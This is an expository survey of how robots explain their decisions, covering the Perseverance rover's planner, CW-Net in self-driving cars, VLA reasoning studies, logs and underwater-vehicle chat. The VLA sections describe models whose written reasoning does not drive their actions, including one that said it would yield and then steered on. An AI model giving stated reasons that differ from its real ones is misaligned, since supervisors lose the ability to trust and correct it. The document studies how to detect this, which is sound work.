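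The reconstructed schedule also affects the next plan. SSim can start its simulation from the last schedule the rover reported, so an error in the reconstruction could also make the operators' forecast for the next day wrong.

### Training people and limiting the planner

JPL gave the planner more freedom in stages. Between May and July 2023, the planner controlled the rover on Mars in three trials. The first lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added radio sessions, heating and sleep. In the third, the planner ran real activities for an entire sol.

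When regular use began in October, the planner could start activities early or late, but had to keep them in order. The ground software automatically limited how far they could move. Later, operators let the planner change the order and add optional activities when there was time and energy to spare. Connell and colleagues thought the temporary limits were worth the extra development work because they helped build trust.

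The limits also made the planner easier to predict, which reduced the need for explanations, but they kept it from using some of the time and energy it saved. Once operators trusted the planner, removing the limits became the team's highest priority other than fixing urgent faults. JPL never turned on some of the planner's more complicated features, because their value to operators did not justify the cost.

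In July 2023, over 150 staff took Flight School, a course with seven sessions and more than ten hours of material. They learned to write constraints, read the rover's data and deal with anomalies. Teams also practised planning in tabletop exercises and ran a full rehearsal with a nearly identical rover on Earth. For about the first six months, staff on every planning shift could consult an expert, the OBP Chair, who checked the planner's behaviour and prepared the record of what the rover had done.

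Perseverance's operators can use an explanation full of intervals and priorities because they know the system and can ask a colleague about anything unclear. A rescue team encountering a drone for the first time would not have this preparation, so the operators' experience is poor evidence of what a teammate or bystander could understand.

### How well operators predict the planner

The published evidence on how well operators predict the planner's behavior consists of engineers' observations. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that experienced operators expected the planner to make sensible choices about heating and staying awake, and could be surprised by how "dumb" it was. For example, it may start an activity as soon as the constraints allow, even if waiting for a warmer hour would save energy.

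The team taught operators to expect activities to start as early as possible nine times out of ten, instead of trying to explain each of these choices. It also built a tool to help operators choose better time windows. The nine-in-ten figure is a rule of thumb, not a measured rate, but an operator who knows it can predict a new schedule without studying the algorithm.

Heating was harder to predict because the software includes workarounds for old hardware and software limits, and operators cannot see these workarounds. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the rover sometimes seemed to disobey the laws of physics. A better explanation of the schedule would not easily correct an operator's mental model, because the explanation leaves out the workarounds.

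JPL dealt with some of these problems by changing the plan automatically. In an earlier talk, *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2025) describes a rule for heated activities that can move by less than 15 minutes. If the heating takes longer than expected, the rover may miss the activity's latest start time and drop the activity. The ground software therefore adds a helper activity 20 minutes earlier, which makes the rover wake up and start heating sooner. This uses more energy, but operators do not have to understand the heating software to avoid losing the activity.

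The simulator has to estimate how long activities will take, how much charge the battery will have and how warm the equipment will be. A small error in an estimated duration can trigger rescheduling in the simulation but not on Mars, or the reverse. The team considered simulating many versions of each day but chose to simulate the most likely one, because the constraints usually leave few ways for the day to go.

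Energy forecasts often underestimate how much energy the rover will have. Over more than 300 sols, the rover completed 96 percent of its optional activities, according to Chien's informal analysis. Operators had marked them as optional because they might not fit, and Hazelrig and colleagues say that many ran even when the ground model predicted too little energy. Operators could therefore predict whether these activities would run better from experience than from the model. Even when operators know that an activity will run, they may not know when. One film of dust devils started two hours earlier than planned, which delighted the scientist.

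Waldram counted 25 incident reports related to the new system by early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Operators caught far more of these problems on the ground than on the rover, and none led the mission to abandon the planner. This is encouraging evidence that the checks before each plan work, though the reports do not show how many problems Crosscheck helped find.

Operators now finish a plan for a single sol in under six hours on average, about an hour less than when the planner took over. Having to understand the planner evidently has not slowed them down much. But their other tools improved too, and no published study has compared operators working with and without Crosscheck. Researchers could make that comparison on Earth by giving two groups of trained human planners the same failed schedules to repair. One group would have Crosscheck's explanations, and the other would have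 only the schedule and the list of constraints.

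## How can a partner tell whether the stated reason is the real one?

Perseverance's engineers can check an explanation of a schedule change by rerunning the code that made the schedule, but most people who work with robots cannot do this. When the search drone turns for home and reports a failed camera, its supervisor has only the message and whatever her screen shows, and the message may be wrong even if it is clear and sensible.

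### Reasons read from the decision and reasons composed afterwards

A faithful explanation reports what caused the decision. The surest way to get one is to read it from the process that made the decision, as a program does when it looks up which condition in its goal-plan tree ruled out a branch. The alternative is to compose a reason separately, as when a language model uses a drone's camera images and flight path to write a sentence that would account for a turn. That explanation may be correct, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

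To tell whether a stated reason is the real one, a partner needs to know where it came from, not when the robot gave it. The rover's engineers get their explanations hours late, but those explanations come from the same code that makes the decisions. A car can display a reason before it moves even when something else caused the movement.

Suppose engineers train a language model to compose reasons for a car's stops, using thousands of video clips in which people have explained why a car stopped. The model learns which reasons usually go with which scenes. When the car stops at a red light, the model gives the light as the reason, which is nearly always correct. But suppose a software fault stops the car on a clear road while a pedestrian stands on the pavement. The clips contain many stops for pedestrians and none for this fault, so the model wrongly gives the pedestrian as the reason. More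 clips of the same kind would not help, because the people who explained them had no access to the car's software.

Composed explanations are therefore most likely to fail when a robot behaves oddly, which is also when people most want an explanation. A test that covers only ordinary driving could miss the problem.

### A planner that has to decide through readable concepts

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional tried to avoid this by making a car's decisions depend on concepts that people can read. They described the system, CW-Net (concept-wrapper network), in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and published the work in *Nature* in September 2026.

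CW-Net modifies an existing planner, a neural network trained on 80 hours of human driving. The original planner works like this:

1. It takes in a description of the scene, including the road users, the map and the car's route.
2. It generates a set of candidate paths.
3. It turns each path, together with the scene, into a list of numbers.
4. A final layer converts each list into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving. The car follows the path with the highest score.

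The numbers in step 3 mean nothing to a person. CW-Net therefore replaces the final layer with two new ones. The first is a concept classifier, which estimates how strongly each path and scene match concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second scores the path using only those estimates:

score of path i = R′(C(zᵢ))

Here zᵢ is the list of numbers for path i, C is the concept classifier and R′ is the new scoring layer. Because R′ receives only the concept values from C, a parked van or a bend in the road can affect the choice only by changing those values. The safety driver sees them as percentages on a screen.

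The team left the rest of the network unchanged and trained the new layers both to recognise labelled types of scene and to choose the same paths as the original planner. In simulation, CW-Net's driving scores differed from the original's by less than 1 percent. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, which describes the *Nature* version, the training data for the concepts contained 130 million example scenes.

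The screen shows the concept values only for the path that the car chose, although the choice depends on how that path compares with the others. Suppose the scoring layer simply adds two concept values:

| | Stop | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| Close to another vehicle | 70% | 70% |
| Approaching stopped vehicle | 35% | 10% |
| Score | 105 | 80 |

The car stopped because of "approaching stopped vehicle." "Close to another vehicle" has the highest value on the screen, but that value is the same for both paths, so it had no effect on the choice. A driver who asks why the car stopped instead of driving on also needs to see the second column, which shows the values for driving on, because explaining why one option was chosen over another requires comparing the two.

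### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues tried CW-Net in a real car with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. All three tests they report took place on a closed course or private lot.

In one test, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the screen pointed to "close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver steered away from them by hand and switched self-driving back on. The value for "close to another vehicle" fell, and the car drove off.

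Kenny and colleagues used a variant of CW-Net for this test. The car's behaviour once it was further from the parked vehicles is good evidence that the explanation on the screen was right. It isn't conclusive, because steering the car away also changed its position relative to everything else.

In another test, the car repeatedly braked beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still braked in the same place, so the cone was not needed to make it stop. After the two runs were aligned in time, their concept curves differed by 1.12 and their speed curves by 1.6, on a distance measure that averaged more than 200 for random events.

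The test doesn't show what did make the car stop. Kenny and colleagues describe the car as hallucinating a stopped vehicle, but they acknowledge that CW-Net cannot explain why it matched this spot to that type of scene.

In the cyclist test, the driver approached a cyclist and switched on self-driving at a speed that felt safe. The car always stopped, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 percent throughout. Over several runs, the driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

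The caution was justified. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit them. A separate, rule-based safety system overrode the planner and stopped the car. Without the screen, the driver would have had good reason to believe that the planner could handle cyclists.

### What CW-Net's explanations are faithful to

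Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful. In the standard design, the concept values do determine the planner's choice, but this doesn't guarantee that each value represents the concept named in its label.

On test data, the concept classifier had an average precision of 23 percent (the share of its detections that are correct) and an average recall of 77 percent (the share of real cases that it detects). If it had these rates for stopped vehicles, and the car was approaching one at 100 moments during a long drive, the classifier would detect 77 of those moments. It would also report a stopped vehicle at about 258 other moments, so more than three quarters of its reports would be false alarms.

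A false alarm can still make the car brake. "I stopped because I was approaching a stopped vehicle" would then accurately describe the car's calculation, even though no stopped vehicle was there. The label may also misdescribe what triggers the concept. For example, the concept might respond to a narrowing lane, because many stopped vehicles in the training data stood where the road narrowed. A driver who knew this could predict where the car would brake, while one who trusted the label would expect false alarms anywhere.

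The cyclist test shows a different gap in CW-Net's explanations, which cover only the planner, even though other modules in the car can overrule it. In that test, the safety system decided to brake, and no concept triggered the decision. Momchil Tomov of Motional, one of the system's developers, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that if the car brakes, it is because a concept triggered it, but this was not true in the cyclist test. To explain the car's behavior, the software would also have to record which module sent the final command. The driver could then have seen "Backup system braked; planner did not respond to cyclist" and slowed down on the next run, instead of working it out from a low percentage.

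Many robots have the same structure. The search drone may have a planner that chooses where to search, an autopilot that keeps it level, and a separate rule that sends it home when the radio link fails. If the planner's software explains every turn, it will sometimes explain a turn that the autopilot or the return rule caused.

### Whether people changed their minds

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people, based on the three track tests. Some participants saw CW-Net's explanation for each event and others saw a generic one. All participants then rated their agreement with the safety driver's original, mistaken view (for example, that the cone had stopped the car). Agreement averaged 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a very large difference of about 1.6 standard deviations.

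The study shows that people took in the explanations and gave up the mistaken view, but it cannot show that the explanations were true. If the screen had displayed a persuasive false explanation, such as a pothole, people might also have stopped blaming the cone. The evidence for the explanations comes from the track, where the researchers moved the car, removed the cone and investigated the cyclist stops.

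A better test is whether people can predict what the car will do next, because a false explanation should eventually make their predictions worse. MIT News reports that the team ran this test in larger online studies, using situations recorded on roads in Las Vegas, and that CW-Net's explanations significantly improved people's predictions. The tests with a safety driver were on a private track, so they do not show whether a driver in traffic would have time to read the percentages.

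### Robots that write their reasoning before they move

CW-Net gives a driver a few fixed concepts, while other robots write whole sentences. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images and text and produces movements. Before producing a path, some of these models write out their reasoning, for example that a pedestrian is entering the crossing and the car should slow down.

This text comes before the movement but may not be the reason for it. The part of the model that produces the path usually also has access to the camera pictures and the car's recent motion, so it can produce the same path regardless of the text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot chose its action. Reasoning can be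 functional without being faithful, so better driving does not show that a car's explanations are true.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), an early test of whether a driving model's written reasoning affects its plan, trained models with different kinds of information removed. Planning scores fell sharply without information about the car's own motion and route, but changed little without the written reasoning. The paper suggests that the reasoning is a byproduct of training and does not determine the plan.

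That comparison shows that a model can learn to plan without written reasoning, but not whether a model that writes its reasoning uses it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing the reasoning text of four trained models and checking whether the path changed. Some edits reversed the decision, such as changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". Others replaced it with a decision from another scene or with meaningless filler.

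A path may shift slightly when any word changes, so the researchers also reworded each text without changing its meaning. They then measured the effect of meaning as:

Δ = (path change after the edit) − (path change after the rewording)

For example, if reversing the decision moves the path by 30 centimetres and harmless rewording moves it by 25, the change in meaning accounts for only 5 centimetres. To judge whether the effect was large, the researchers compared it with the effect of blanking the car's cameras.

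In all four models, changing the meaning of the text had little effect on the path compared with blanking the cameras. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since almost any change would have a small effect compared with removing the car's view of the road. It also makes sense for a false sentence to have little effect, because if the text describes a clear road and the camera shows a pedestrian, the car should follow the camera. But in that case the sentence does not control the car, and a safety driver should not rely on it as if it did.

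### Why other tests found that the text does matter

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, seem to have found the opposite. They work at the carmaker Li Auto and tested a model that writes its reasoning before choosing a direction or drawing a path. When they replaced the reasoning with text that didn't fit the scene, the model's score for choosing directions collapsed:

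| Reasoning given to the model | Score for choosing the direction | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| Its own, with the directions randomly inverted | 16.80% | 1.88 m |
| Text that did not fit the scene | 11.84% | 2.00 m |

The direction clearly depended on the text, but the path depended on it much less. The worst text cut the direction score by more than 80 percent but increased the path error by only 9 percent, and inverting the directions increased the path error by about 3 percent.

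This may explain most of the disagreement with Manalu and colleagues, who measured only paths. The model can more or less copy a direction, which is a single choice, from the end of its reasoning. But a path has many points that must fit the road, and the model gets most of the information for those from the camera. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found a similar pattern with a simulated robot arm, whose actions depended on its written reasoning mainly in tasks where the scene alone did not determine the goal. A test of one model on one kind of output is therefore weak evidence of whether another robot's explanations are faithful.

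Lin and colleagues also trained their model to decide first and explain afterwards. Its direction score was 74.50 percent, compared with 72.14 percent when it reasoned first and 73.49 percent when it wrote no reasoning. On a simulated robot arm, the success rate was 69.2 percent when the model decided first, 67.1 percent when it reasoned first and 62.0 percent without reasoning. Learning to write explanations seems to have improved the model, even though the explanations came too late to influence its decisions.

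The better-performing design explains each decision after making it, so the explanation cannot have caused the decision. The gain for the driving model was small, and Lin and colleagues note that the designs also differed in training. But a designer who cares mainly about driving scores may well choose to explain afterwards, and a safety driver would not see the difference on the screen.

### Consistent explanations can still be unfaithful

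A partner can easily reject an explanation that contradicts the robot's behaviour. *Do What You Say* (2025) proposes comparing a robot's written plan with the physical outcome of its actions while the robot runs, and calls a mismatch between the two a faithfulness gap.

Foutter and colleagues trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check more of the explanation. It looks at five links:

- whether the description matches the scene
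- whether the justification follows from the description
- whether the chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification
- whether the path carries out the manoeuvre
- whether the path also fits the justification.

The researchers then rewarded a driving model for passing these five checks and for producing accurate paths. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4 percent of its outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4 percent for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. Its path error was about 4 percent higher than the other model's. Another AI model, rather than a person, judged the outputs, but it had mostly agreed with human judges in an earlier test.

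Foutter and colleagues say that passing a check for contradictions does not prove an explanation faithful. A model could produce its path directly from the camera pictures and learn to write text that fits the path, and a supervisor who ran only that check would approve the text.

They also tested unusual situations by using an image generator to add a hazard, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a falling cyclist, to 66 driving scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio produced a suitable path in about 21 scenes and mentioned the hazard suitably in about 12. It did both in a way that matched in only about 5. It therefore often took suitable action without giving the hazard as its reason.

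The models it was compared with succeeded in about 3 scenes each, so the difference is too small to show that the training helped. In one scene, the model rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up. Alpamayo-1.5, an openly available driving model, wrote that it would yield and then steered without slowing. None of the models had trained on generated images, so all of them may have done worse than they would with real hazards.

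Asking a robot more questions does not settle whether its stated reason is the real one. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if they changed. For example, if a car is approaching a green light with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and another car parked at the side, the light is affecting the car now, the pedestrian would affect it by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6 percent of such questions correctly, and four did worse than chance.

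The researchers also had the models produce a path for the changed scene. Across models, there was no statistically significant correlation between answering well and producing a suitable path. Many paths changed too much or stayed the same as in the original scene. A safety driver would therefore have learned little about how a car would drive by asking it questions, even if it answered them well.

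### Tying the words to something the robot used

Designers can make a stated fact affect what a robot does by using it to limit the robot's options directly. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes a driving system that combines Drive-JEPA, a trained planner that proposes and scores candidate paths, with a language model that outputs facts about the scene, such as whether the light is red or how far ahead the road is clear. A separate program then removes or shortens any path that conflicts with those facts. If the car stops because the program removed every path through a red light, an engineer can trace the stop to the stated fact that the light was red.

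The method explains only what the program changed, not why the planner chose its path from those that remained. The stated facts can also be wrong. Limiting the car's path to the stated free distance helped mainly in scenes where the planner was already failing and made driving worse in the others, so a reason can be real and still make the robot perform badly.

A language model can also put a robot's own records into words, without influencing the robot at all. Fouilhé and colleagues did this when they had a conventional planner compute conflicts between goals and a language model describe them. This is safer than having the model guess a reason from the camera pictures, because a person can compare each statement with a record. But the wording can still introduce errors. Suppose the search drone's log contains these entries:

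- 14:12:03: turned for home
- 14:12:09: camera fault detected
- 14:12:10: battery at 38 units.

A language model might write, "I turned for home because my camera failed." If the log shows that the turn came first, the fault as logged cannot have caused it, and the model has added the causal link itself. The model could also leave out an entry that matters, or describe a fault from an earlier flight as if it had just happened.

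The designer can reduce these errors by having the decision program record the cause. The log would contain "turned for home; condition: radio link lost", and the language model would only have to turn this into a sentence. The software can attach the log entry to the sentence so that the supervisor can open it. If the program recorded no cause, the drone should say so: "I turned for home at 14:12. I have no recorded reason. My camera failed six seconds later."

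### Changing the supposed cause

The traffic cone test checks an explanation by changing the supposed cause, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. The same method works on robots whose software nobody can read. Suppose a drone with a learned controller always turns for home after 40 minutes, with 20 units of battery left. It may be responding to the battery or to the clock. An engineer could launch it with 60 units instead of 100. At the usual rate of two units a minute, it would reach 20 units after 20 minutes. If it turned back then, the battery would be the likely reason. If it kept flying, the clock would be more likely, and the engineer would have to bring it home by hand before the battery ran out.

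Manalu and colleagues did something similar with pictures. They took objects that the driving models had named as reasons, erased them from the camera images and ran the models again. Looking at both the new explanation and the new behaviour gives four possible results:

| The explanation | The behaviour | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The object may well have been the reason |
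| Changes | Stays the same | The words follow the scene, but the behaviour has another cause |
| Stays the same | Changes | The object mattered, but the explanation does not keep up with the scene |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The object was probably not the reason |

The engineer should first repeat the run without changing anything, because some robots vary from run to run. A harmless change, like the rewording in Manalu and colleagues' study, is also a useful comparison. If erasing a cloud changes the car's behavior, a change after erasing a cyclist is weaker evidence that the cyclist was the real reason.

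Unchanged behaviour does not always mean the stated reason was false. If the drone has both a failed camera and a low battery, either may be enough to send it home. Repairing the camera would then make no difference, even if the camera fault had triggered the turn. The engineer would have to correct each problem separately and then both together.

A stated reason can also pass this check and still leave out something important. If the researchers had removed the cyclist from the track, the car would presumably have driven on. That would have confirmed that the car stopped for the cyclist, but it would not have shown that the backup system stopped it.

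### Comparing the statement with the log

A log can reveal which part of the robot acted. For the cyclist test, it might look like this:

| Time | Module | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11.0 | Perception | Cyclist 18 metres ahead |
| 10:02:11.1 | Planner | Keep going; "close to cyclist" below 1% |
| 10:02:12.4 | Backup system | Planned path would hit an object; brake |
| 10:02:12.5 | Brakes | Applied on command from backup system |

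These invented entries contain what an engineer would need to discover that the planner had ignored the cyclist: the order of events, the information each module had and the source of the final command. To check an explanation, the engineer also needs a record of what the robot told people and when.

The log must come from the modules that made the decision. If the robot composes an explanation and stores it under "reason", comparing the explanation with that entry can't show whether it is true. The entries also need a shared clock, because an error of a few seconds could make the drone's camera fault appear to come before the turn.

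A log is better at disproving a reason than at proving one. It can show that the drone turned before its camera failed, which rules out the failure as the reason. Even if the camera failed first, the drone may have turned for another reason. With a neural network, most of the log may consist of numbers that no one can interpret. The robot should then save the network's inputs and the exact version of the software, so that engineers can rerun the decision as the rover's team does. They can also change one input at a time, which is much safer than experimenting with a real cyclist. The rerun can show how the network's first response would change, but not how other people on the road would have reacted to it.

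A recorder like those on aircraft should store this information where it will survive a crash and where the software that writes explanations cannot alter it. The IEEE 7001 standard defines five levels of transparency for each group of people, which can help a buyer specify what the robot must provide. For example, a rescue service might ask for a high level for accident investigators and a simpler one for the teams on the hillside. A robot could meet either level and still sometimes give a wrong explanation, so the service would also need someone to compare explanations with the records.

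### Asking the robot what it will do next

A stated reason usually implies how the robot will behave in the future. If the drone turned back because its battery fell to 20 units, it should turn back at 20 units tomorrow. An engineer can ask the drone what it would do in a new situation, record the answer, and then create that situation to check whether the drone does what it predicted.

A robot's predictions about its own actions help test its stated reason only in situations where different reasons would lead to different actions. A car that keeps to its lane 95 percent of the time can predict that it will do so and be right 95 percent of the time, which would reveal nothing about its reasons. A freezing day that drains a drone's battery early is a more useful test. If the drone says that it will turn back early and then keeps flying, its stated reason is wrong or at least incomplete.

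Correct predictions are weaker evidence that the stated reason is the real one. The drone might run its planner ahead and report the result, even if nothing in its software corresponds to the reason it gives. Its predictions would still help the team on the rope, who mainly need to know where the drone is going, but an engineer trying to fix the drone also needs to know what causes its behavior.

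A supervisor can rarely run these checks while a robot is working. She cannot relaunch the drone with less battery in the middle of a search, and she may have only seconds to decide whether to take over. Engineers have to run the checks beforehand and pass on the results. The drone's messages could then show whether a cause was recorded or guessed. She would have reason to move the antenna if the message read "Returning: radio link lost, recorded by the autopilot", but if it read "Returning: possibly because of the camera", she would need to look at the pictures before doing anything else.

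## What have other robots at work outside the laboratory shown?

Engineers can check an explanation on a test site, but whether it helps anyone also depends on where that person is and what else they are doing. A supervisor on a windy hillside may miss half of a message that she would understand perfectly at a desk. Research on explanation rarely gets as far as the hillside. It produces four kinds of evidence:

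- Survey: people read about a robot or watch a recording, then answer questions.
- Simulation: people do a task with a robot that exists only in software.
- Field trial: researchers take a robot to a real place for a limited time.
- Routine operation: people rely on the robot in their ordinary work.

Most experiments belong to the first two kinds. Participants in the DroneResponse study watched recordings of simulated drones. The CW-Net car was a real vehicle with a safety driver, but it drove only on closed courses. Perseverance is in routine operation, but its engineers have published observations rather than controlled comparisons.

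Even outside the laboratory, a robot may not be making its own decisions. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person controls the robot while everyone around it believes that it controls itself. Researchers can use such a study to learn what people want to know, but not whether a robot could answer truthfully, because the reasons for the robot's actions are the hidden person's.

### Asking an underwater vehicle "why" and "why not"

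An autonomous underwater vehicle surveying the seabed is out of its operator's sight and often out of contact. Over any distance it has to communicate by sound, which is slow and unreliable and carries a few kilometres at best. Its software may also change the plan. SeeByte's Neptune control system, for example, can send a vehicle to a different objective when the current shifts or a sensor finds something new. The operator then sees a track on the map that differs from the one they approved.

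Researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh worked with SeeByte on MIRIAM, a chat program that runs beside the map. Operators can ask it about a vehicle's battery or the progress of a survey. Later versions also answer questions such as why a vehicle is spiralling up, or why it is not visiting a certain target. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, describe how the program finds its reasons:

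1. An expert watches videos of missions and explains aloud what the vehicle is doing and why.
2. The researchers turn these explanations into a decision tree that links each behaviour to its possible reasons.
3. When the operator asks a question, the program checks the tree against the mission's history and current status.
4. It labels each remaining reason with high confidence (above 80 percent), medium confidence (40 to 80 percent) or low confidence.
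5. It puts the reasons into sentence templates. The researchers chose templates because customers such as the military prefer fixed wording.

For example, a vehicle that is spiralling up may be getting a GPS fix before a survey or moving to its safe depth. The program first gives both reasons with medium confidence. Once the vehicle reaches the survey area, the program can confirm with high confidence that the reason was the GPS fix.

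The method infers the vehicle's reasons without reading its decision process, so it works with any control software, including a neural network, and with whatever data has got through the water. Like other composed explanations, its answers are least reliable when the vehicle behaves oddly. The confidence labels show the operator that the answer is an inference, but even a "high" label can be wrong if the expert never saw the true cause and the tree has no branch for it.

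Chiyah Garcia and colleagues compared three styles of answer in an online study of 21 people who worked on underwater-vehicle software. Each watched three recorded missions with the chat alongside, and no live vehicle took part. They rated how far the explanations had increased their understanding, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Style of answer | Understanding of how the vehicles work | Understanding of what they were doing | Trust |
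|---|---|---|---|
| All possible reasons, briefly | 5.57 | 6.14 | 72% |
| All possible reasons, in detail | 5.05 | 5.57 | 77% |
| Only the likeliest reason, in detail | 4.81 | 5.19 | 68% |

The brief list of reasons scored significantly higher than the other styles on both kinds of understanding. The differences in trust and satisfaction were not significant. The single reason probably did worst because it could change. In one video, the most likely reason was different when the operator asked a second time, so the program's explanations seemed inconsistent. Operators who had heard all the reasons already knew about the other possibility.

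These differences in how well professionals felt they understood are small, and each group had seven people. Every group received explanations, so the study has no baseline without them. A later paper on the system, *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020), says only that explanations "marginally improved" operators' mental models.

*Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of situation awareness. Sixteen SeeByte employees followed a simulated mission at eight times normal speed, using both the map and the chat. The researchers paused the mission to ask eight questions, such as whether the battery would last to the recovery point. Participants answered 85 percent correctly on average. They used the chat more than the map, even though they had helped to develop the map interface. On average, they used the chat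 for 6.3 of the eight answers and the map for 3.9, sometimes using both for the same answer.

People who used the chat more also answered more questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.72 after the researchers allowed for how strongly each person preferred spatial diagrams. Later papers from the group cite this as evidence that adding chat improves situation awareness, but nobody in the study worked without chat. People who were good at following the mission may also have been quicker to use a new tool. This version of the chat reported status but didn't give reasons. When one participant asked what a "general electric fault" was, the program could not explain.

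MIRIAM was first tested with a real vehicle in a Scottish sea loch. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Willners and colleagues, 2018) describes six days of trials over about six weeks. A robot boat relayed the vehicle's acoustic messages by WiFi, so that an operator on shore could ask about a short survey's progress and the vehicle's state.

The trial exposed two problems that had not appeared in simulation. The simulator had treated vehicles as always available over WiFi, so MIRIAM could not properly handle a real vehicle that was only intermittently available. The real vehicle also used a different message format, which affected the position that MIRIAM reported. Any explanation that depended on that position could therefore have been wrong too, even if the expert's decision tree was good. The trial tested the connection, and the paper does not measure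 what the operator understood or compare MIRIAM with the map alone.

In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023), Robb, Liu and Hastie returned to simulation to study failures. They analysed responses from 238 people recruited online, who watched videos of an inspection robot at a gas station. In five of the videos the robot failed, for instance because its battery was low. Participants chose the cause from a list, read the robot's explanation and chose again.

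Restating the goal ("My goal was to move from Point A to Point B") changed little. Explanations that gave the circumstances, such as low power, helped people identify the cause. Explanations that recounted what the robot had done before it stopped, but not why, made people more confident but not more accurate. An operator who reads that a vehicle "departed, slowed and stopped" may therefore feel ready to act while being wrong about the fault. The full version, with both history and circumstances, did best, but the participants were lay people, and Robb and colleagues suggest that expert operators might prefer something shorter.

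### Passengers on real roads

An explanation can help a passenger in a highly automated car, who has no driving to do, decide whether to worry. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, tested this in real vehicles on the road, using mixed reality to add graphics to what passengers saw. They compared displays of what the car had perceived, what its software was attending to, and both together. Each display appeared either all the time or only when the situation was risky.

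Showing passengers what the car had perceived improved their sense of usability, trust, safety and situation awareness without adding mental effort, even though it did not explain why the car acted as it did. The estimated risk was also useful for deciding when to show an explanation, particularly when passengers had too much information to take in.

This early on-road evidence favours simple displays, but passengers can wrongly assume that the car is responding to everything on the screen. In the CW-Net cyclist test, a display of detected objects would have correctly shown the cyclist and reassured everyone on board, even though the planner was not responding to him. A robotaxi rider would have no way of knowing this.

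Kim's group then studied when passengers want explanations. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024) drove people on real roads in a car that seemed automated but had a hidden driver, because legal and safety constraints ruled out a truly automated car. They collected 15.2 hours of data on when passengers wanted an explanation, what they wanted explained, how the car moved, and the passengers' posture and bodily signals. Earlier researchers had asked people to judge from driving videos when an explanation was necessary, but people watching a video cannot feel the car brake.

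The car's movements and the passengers' physiological responses were the most useful data for predicting when passengers wanted an explanation. A car could therefore learn to explain a sudden manoeuvre and stay quiet on a smooth stretch. But a person was driving, so the dataset contains no automated decisions to explain. It shows when passengers wanted explanations and cannot be used to test whether a car's explanations would match the actual reasons for its decisions.

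*Enhancing Passenger-Vehicle Interaction* reports that explanations combining speech and visuals improved the experience of passengers who were free to attend to them. For passengers busy with another task, the combination was worse than no explanation. Part of the benefit of an automated car is that passengers can read during the ride, and they lose some of that benefit when an explanation of a lane change interrupts them.

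### Robots that arrive without an introduction

Passengers know what their car is for, but people in Astor Place, a plaza in Manhattan, had no sign to explain the two rubbish bins driving among the café tables in autumn 2022. For *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025) had operators steer the bins from hiding for ten hours over two weeks. They identified 274 interactions on video and interviewed 65 individuals or groups. Because the stakes were far lower than in a rescue or on a road, the researchers could leave the robots unexplained and see what people would conclude.

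People read meaning into the robot bins' accidental behaviour. Some asked a bin whether it wanted their rubbish and took its wobble over uneven ground as a yes. One woman took a technical delay as a sign that the bin had refused her rubbish. When one bin got stuck and the other bumped it free, a passer-by asked whether they were fighting. Strangers will read signals into a robot's behaviour whether or not its designers intend any, so legible motion, which is meant to make the robot's goal clear, has to compete with those unintended signals.

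Most of what people said in the interviews went beyond how the bins moved. They wanted to know who had put the bins there and why, and guessed that it was a joke, an art project or an experiment. Fourteen people raised concerns about the cameras, and few asked technical questions. Bu and colleagues found that people usually tried to work out why the robot was there before they worked out how to use it, and that their conclusion affected how they treated it. One woman who liked the idea demonstrated a bin to a stranger. A man who kept asking passers-by who was responsible got no answer and pulled a bin over. The researchers assume that he associated it with surveillance, but they did not interview him.

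People who disliked the bins tended to leave or refuse an interview, so the interviews probably overstate how friendly the public was. Bu and colleagues recommend signs that state the robot's owner and purpose, and also icons that show what happens to the video. Signs would not have explained the wobble, and because the team did not test these signs on the bins, nobody knows how many of the misunderstandings they would have prevented.

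These questions are about the researchers' goal, which was to find out how New Yorkers react to robots. A robot's planner doesn't handle that kind of goal. "Collect rubbish from the tables" could come from a goal-plan tree, but no log on the robot would have contained the purpose of the study. Villagers who had not heard about a search would ask the same questions about a rescue drone overhead, and the rescue service would have to answer them.

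### What people do when a robot goes wrong

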